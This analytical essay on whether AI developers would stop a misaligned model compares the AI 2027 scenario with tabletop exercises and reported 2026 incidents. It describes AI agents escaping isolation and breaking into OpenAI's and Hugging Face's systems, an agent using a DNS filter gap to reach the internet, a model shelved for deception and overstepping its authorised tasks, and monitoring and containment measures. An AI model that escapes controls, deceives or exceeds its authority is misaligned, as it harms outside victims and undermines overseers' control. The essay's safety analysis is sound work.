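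In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of whom had served at the most senior level. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group had only officials.

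The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to mobilise quickly to deter a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they would want to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. Once they knew an AI was responsible, all four groups wanted to attack it and said cooperation with China would be vital.

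This counts against the idea that American officials are too afraid of China to cooperate under any circumstances. After one briefing, the same people went from preparing for a possible war with China to asking for a back channel to Beijing. But the briefing gave them certainty, which the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* never gets. The AI had already killed people, and nobody in the room was making money from it or relying on it for advice. Under those conditions, it would be surprising if anyone had argued for leaving it alone.

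The first turn is in some ways more like the committee's problem, because the evidence is ambiguous. Players did consider a rogue AI among other suspects, which supports Kraus's complaint that nobody in the Sable story thinks of it. But they also knew the exercise was about advanced AI, which must have helped. An AI trying to avoid blame would have an obvious reason to make its attack look Chinese.

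Under the exercise's rules, the AI never communicates with the players, so it can't persuade them. Some players wanted to understand its psychology and motives better so that they could talk to it. It would be interesting to see what happened if it answered.

In every run, at least some players also argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against attacks like this, and wanted a plan for continuing AI research and development during an attack. The request is reasonable, but it shows how hard AI might be to give up. Even people fighting an AI may want to build another one, and they would have to decide quickly whether to trust it.

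RAND has since used the same method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members in a simulated crisis. These exercises prepare governments for an emergency, but they are less useful for studying the months beforehand, when somebody could still have decided not to use the AI.

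### When somebody plays the AI

The *AI 2027* team's exercise covers those months, and one player takes the role of the AI. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part, as have congressional staff and journalists. According to the AI Futures Project, most games end with somebody building superintelligence, and sometimes inattentive governments let the leading company take power. The team hasn't published how often each ending occurs or how often players saw warning signs and continued.

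In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, describes playing the AI in a tabletop game with about a dozen people. The players included a President, a chief of staff and one person who represented the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months. A dice roll determined the AI's values. It wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose.

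Adler admits that a real superintelligence would come up with better plans. It would presumably also be more persuasive. But the game can also make persuasion look too easy, because players who expect a superintelligence to be persuasive may decide that their characters believe what it says. One participant who played two of these games was unsure afterwards whether AIs would be as persuasive in real life as in the exercise.

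In the first of those two games, a competent American government that was very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even Brazil, an economic partner, was too afraid of opposing the Americans to support it. In the second game, China had the competent, worried government, and everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in reality. China had nothing to offer a leading country that didn't care about the risk, and the AIs won easily.

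The second game resembles *AI 2027*, in which the President turns down a Chinese offer. Together, the games suggest that whether the leading country wants to stop matters more than whether the second-place country does. But there were only two games, and the second started about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to try anything else. American safety tests in that game also missed the misalignment because they checked for flagrant misbehaviour that this AI would never have engaged in. Some of the Americans may therefore have been unaware of the problem rather than willing to take the risk.

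In the second game, AI persuasion mattered before the AI was superhuman at it. By a certain point, everyone important needed an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs exploited every conflict between the humans. This fits the reading of *AI 2027* that combines race pressure and persuasion, in which competition makes people depend on an adviser that then misleads them. The evidence is weak because the exercise's designers already expected a similar outcome.

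### OpenAI's agents get out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced some of their safeguards so that the tests would show their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, then those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

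Anthropic also disclosed three intrusions during its own safety tests that month, Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute said the newest models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test, some possibly deceptive. In June another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian Medicare data portal. The government didn't hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

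In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's warning signs are odd readings from inside a model that has done nothing obviously wrong, whereas OpenAI's models had broken into another company, which nobody could dismiss as a false alarm. But a model that breaks out of a hacking test may just be trying too hard to succeed at hacking. The incidents are strong evidence that OpenAI couldn't keep its models within limits, but much weaker evidence that any of them was secretly planning to take over.

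OpenAI slowed development of its forthcoming model, Astra. On 7 August it said that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August) gives Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face attack as the two developments behind the company's concern.

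When OpenAI announced the pause, it had already stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Some of this work had since resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Cailian Press's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026) points out that the two weeks probably began around the time of the company's earlier announcement.

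OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers would check a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator. The goal was to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that this would take about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If a company spent half its computing power running such models, the monitoring would add about 10 percent to its total computing use, a real disadvantage against a rival that doesn't monitor its models this way.

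### Why it stopped, and who believed it

The company said the pause was needed because its models were improving faster than its safeguards. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected capabilities to grow much faster than before, and its CEO, Sam Altman, promised to act whenever capabilities got ahead of safety. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

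Not everyone believed this. Cailian Press presented the announcement as the latest fashionable way for American AI companies to show off how powerful their models are. Some of the people Liu quotes also suspected marketing, and others asked how anyone outside OpenAI could check that it had fixed the problem. One wondered whether companies would start blaming safety when a training run went badly. Outsiders would have trouble telling such a pause from one made for safety.

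OpenAI's commercial position fits either explanation. Its revenue grew from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion in a quarter, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. A company in that position has strong reasons both to avoid delaying its products and to tell investors that its next model is almost too powerful to handle.

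OpenAI may also have been protecting itself. The July attack had an outside victim, and TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening Senate action. When an AI harms outsiders, the people in charge may lose more by carrying on than by stopping. OpenBrain's leaders don't face this pressure in September 2027, because everything suspicious about Agent-4 happens inside the company. The leaked memo causes outrage in October, but Agent-4 still hasn't hurt anyone.

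The August pause shows that a company with an aggressive rival can find enough reasons to slow down for a couple of weeks, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI puts safety ahead of competition.

### The September escape

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards before release.

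On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise was supposed to search a stored copy of the web without access to the real internet. It found a gap in the filter that controls which addresses a computer can look up, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the repair and tried to break the system again, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed.

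The company admitted that its safety case had relied on two assumptions: that the model couldn't reach the internet, and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The incident showed that the first did not fully hold. In *AI 2027*, the safety team's experiments give OpenBrain similar reasons to doubt its safeguards, but OpenBrain carries on.

Shlegeris had argued that even catching an AI trying to escape might not make its developer stop using it. Here the developer did stop, even though the AI had only reached a chatbot, which is much weaker evidence than the theft of its own weights that Shlegeris had in mind. But the developer started using it again on 1 October, after 11 days at most. Shlegeris was worried about what companies do after they have caught the AI several times and got used to it, and one autumn is too short to judge that.

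OpenAI changed the conditions before resuming training. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, frontier training now has no live internet access, the strongest models constantly test the barriers, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In the break-even model, these measures mainly lower c, the chance that a misaligned AI succeeds in taking over, and do less to lower p, the chance that the AI is misaligned.

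In late September, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would put the burden of proof on the company, whereas OpenBrain expects doubters to justify their doubts. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and a company that writes its own safety case can still be too easily satisfied with it.

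Apart from the longer delay to the largest run, the August and September pauses totaled less than four weeks, roughly 40 percent of OpenBrain's two-month lead in the story. A company can usually recover from such a delay, so r, the chance of losing the lead by pausing, hardly rises. These pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't prevent short stops. But they provide very little evidence about whether a company would stop for six months, or what it would do with a system as useful as Agent-4, which speeds up research 50-fold or more.

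### One model shelved, the next released

On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

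This is better evidence against race pressure than either pause, because the company gave misalignment as its reason even though it was behind Anthropic and had a nearly finished product to sell. The sceptical explanation is also less convincing here, since telling customers that a model lies and exceeds its instructions probably doesn't attract them the way calling it too powerful might.

A model like that might not have been worth much to customers anyway. A business that wants an agent to manage its accounts needs one that stays within its authority, so the choice made sense for both safety and profit. Those goals would conflict if a model behaved well with customers and showed worrying signs only in the company's own tests, as Agent-4 does.

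About seven weeks later, in mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it second overall behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). OpenAI stayed competitive despite the delay, which should make the next delay easier to accept.

It is harder to tell whether the new model was safer or only looked safer. OpenBrain also retrained Agent-4 until the warning signs went away. Seven weeks may be enough to fix a model that oversteps its instructions, particularly if the developers can see it doing so. It would be much harder to confirm the fix if the model could detect what they were testing for. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, and says the stricter requirements are slowing it down.

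Shelving a release wouldn't have helped in *AI 2027*, because Agent-4 is never released to the public and does all its damage inside OpenBrain by building its successor. A company that withholds a model from customers reduces the risk of misuse and embarrassing failures. If it still lets the model write code and run experiments, it keeps the risk that the story describes.

### Three dismissals and a worried staff

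On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for danger. He replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

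It may be unfair to compare this case to OpenBrain, which sidelines or fires people sympathetic to AI safety because it fears leaks. Companies have to protect secrets, especially ones that spies want, and the public hasn't seen the investigation. A researcher can also break a reasonable rule while raising a valid concern.

But the dismissals can affect later decisions whoever is right. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, executives will hear fewer objections the next time a model behaves strangely, which could bias their judgment even if nobody intended it.

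On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

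OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Anthropic's answer addresses the danger in *AI 2027* more directly, but it doesn't commit the company to anything.

If Axios is right, this is the closest case to capitulation so far, because people who could stop see warning signs, some of their own staff want them to stop, and they mostly continue. There is no sign that an AI persuaded them. It isn't clear how many employees "many" means, and those who talk to reporters may be more alarmed than their colleagues. Today's models also aren't superintelligent, and an executive who thinks they couldn't take over even if they tried has an honest reason to keep studying them. That executive's estimate of c would be low, but not necessarily biased.

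Less than a week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave some of their reasons for continuing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. They also mention new treatments for diseases, scientific discovery and defence against cyberattacks. They think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

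Competition is only part of the argument in the statement, which presents it partly as a good thing rather than a trap. Someone who believed the whole argument would want to continue even without a Chinese rival. The statement was also made in public by people whose company depends on its conclusion, so it is better evidence of what they are willing to defend than of why they made any particular decision. Companies rarely publish their discussions of these choices.

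### What safety policies say about rivals

Both companies have rules that take competitors into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

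The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less if someone else has already released a model that poses the same danger. This makes sense for misuse, because refusing to help a terrorist with a bioweapon prevents little harm if the terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model.

It makes less sense for misalignment. Suppose there is a chance q that somebody else's AI takes over, and an independent chance x that a company's own AI does. The company's AI then adds

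x × (1 − q)

to the total risk. If q is 30 percent and x is 10 percent, it adds 7 percentage points instead of 10. A reckless rival therefore excuses less than a third of the danger, and the company would need to believe that a takeover by somebody else was almost certain before its own contribution became negligible. (Its own AI might also help to stop the rival's, but only if it is aligned, which is the question.)

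The conditions in the policy are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. A company losing customers to a less careful rival will want to conclude that the adjustment is harmless. The requirement to announce the adjustment is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders can then object.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't seem to make sense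 when competitors were racing ahead (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

Anthropic had a rule for stopping and changed it months before the summer's incidents, giving competition as a main reason. This is a clear example of race pressure. As far as anyone knows, no AI argued for the change. Anthropic also promised more openness, including regular reports on the risks of its models, which should make it somewhat harder for the company to fool itself.

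Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, found the change understandable but worrying. He told TIME that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Vaughan describes something similar at NASA, where each small increase in risk seemed acceptable compared with the last.

One defence of Anthropic is that its old promise may never have been believable. If executives were always going to continue when a rival was close, it is better for the public to know this in advance, and governments couldn't have relied on the promise anyway. But a promise can also push a company to keep it, because breaking it is embarrassing and employees can hold their leaders to it. OpenAI stopped part of its work on Astra after finding that the model might cross a limit the company had set in advance.

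OpenAI wants leading companies to act together to pace development, with governments changing the incentives and helping to check who complies. Both companies say, in different ways, that they would find it easier to stop if others had to stop too. Race pressure could explain this position, but so could a wish to postpone the decision.

According to TIME, Anthropic still promises in its new policy to delay development if its leaders believe both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In the break-even model, these conditions correspond to a low r and a high p, which is when stopping is most clearly worthwhile. Anthropic had the highest-ranked public model by November, so the first condition is plausibly met, although its rivals may have stronger unreleased models. The second depends on how Anthropic's leaders judge the evidence about their own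 product.
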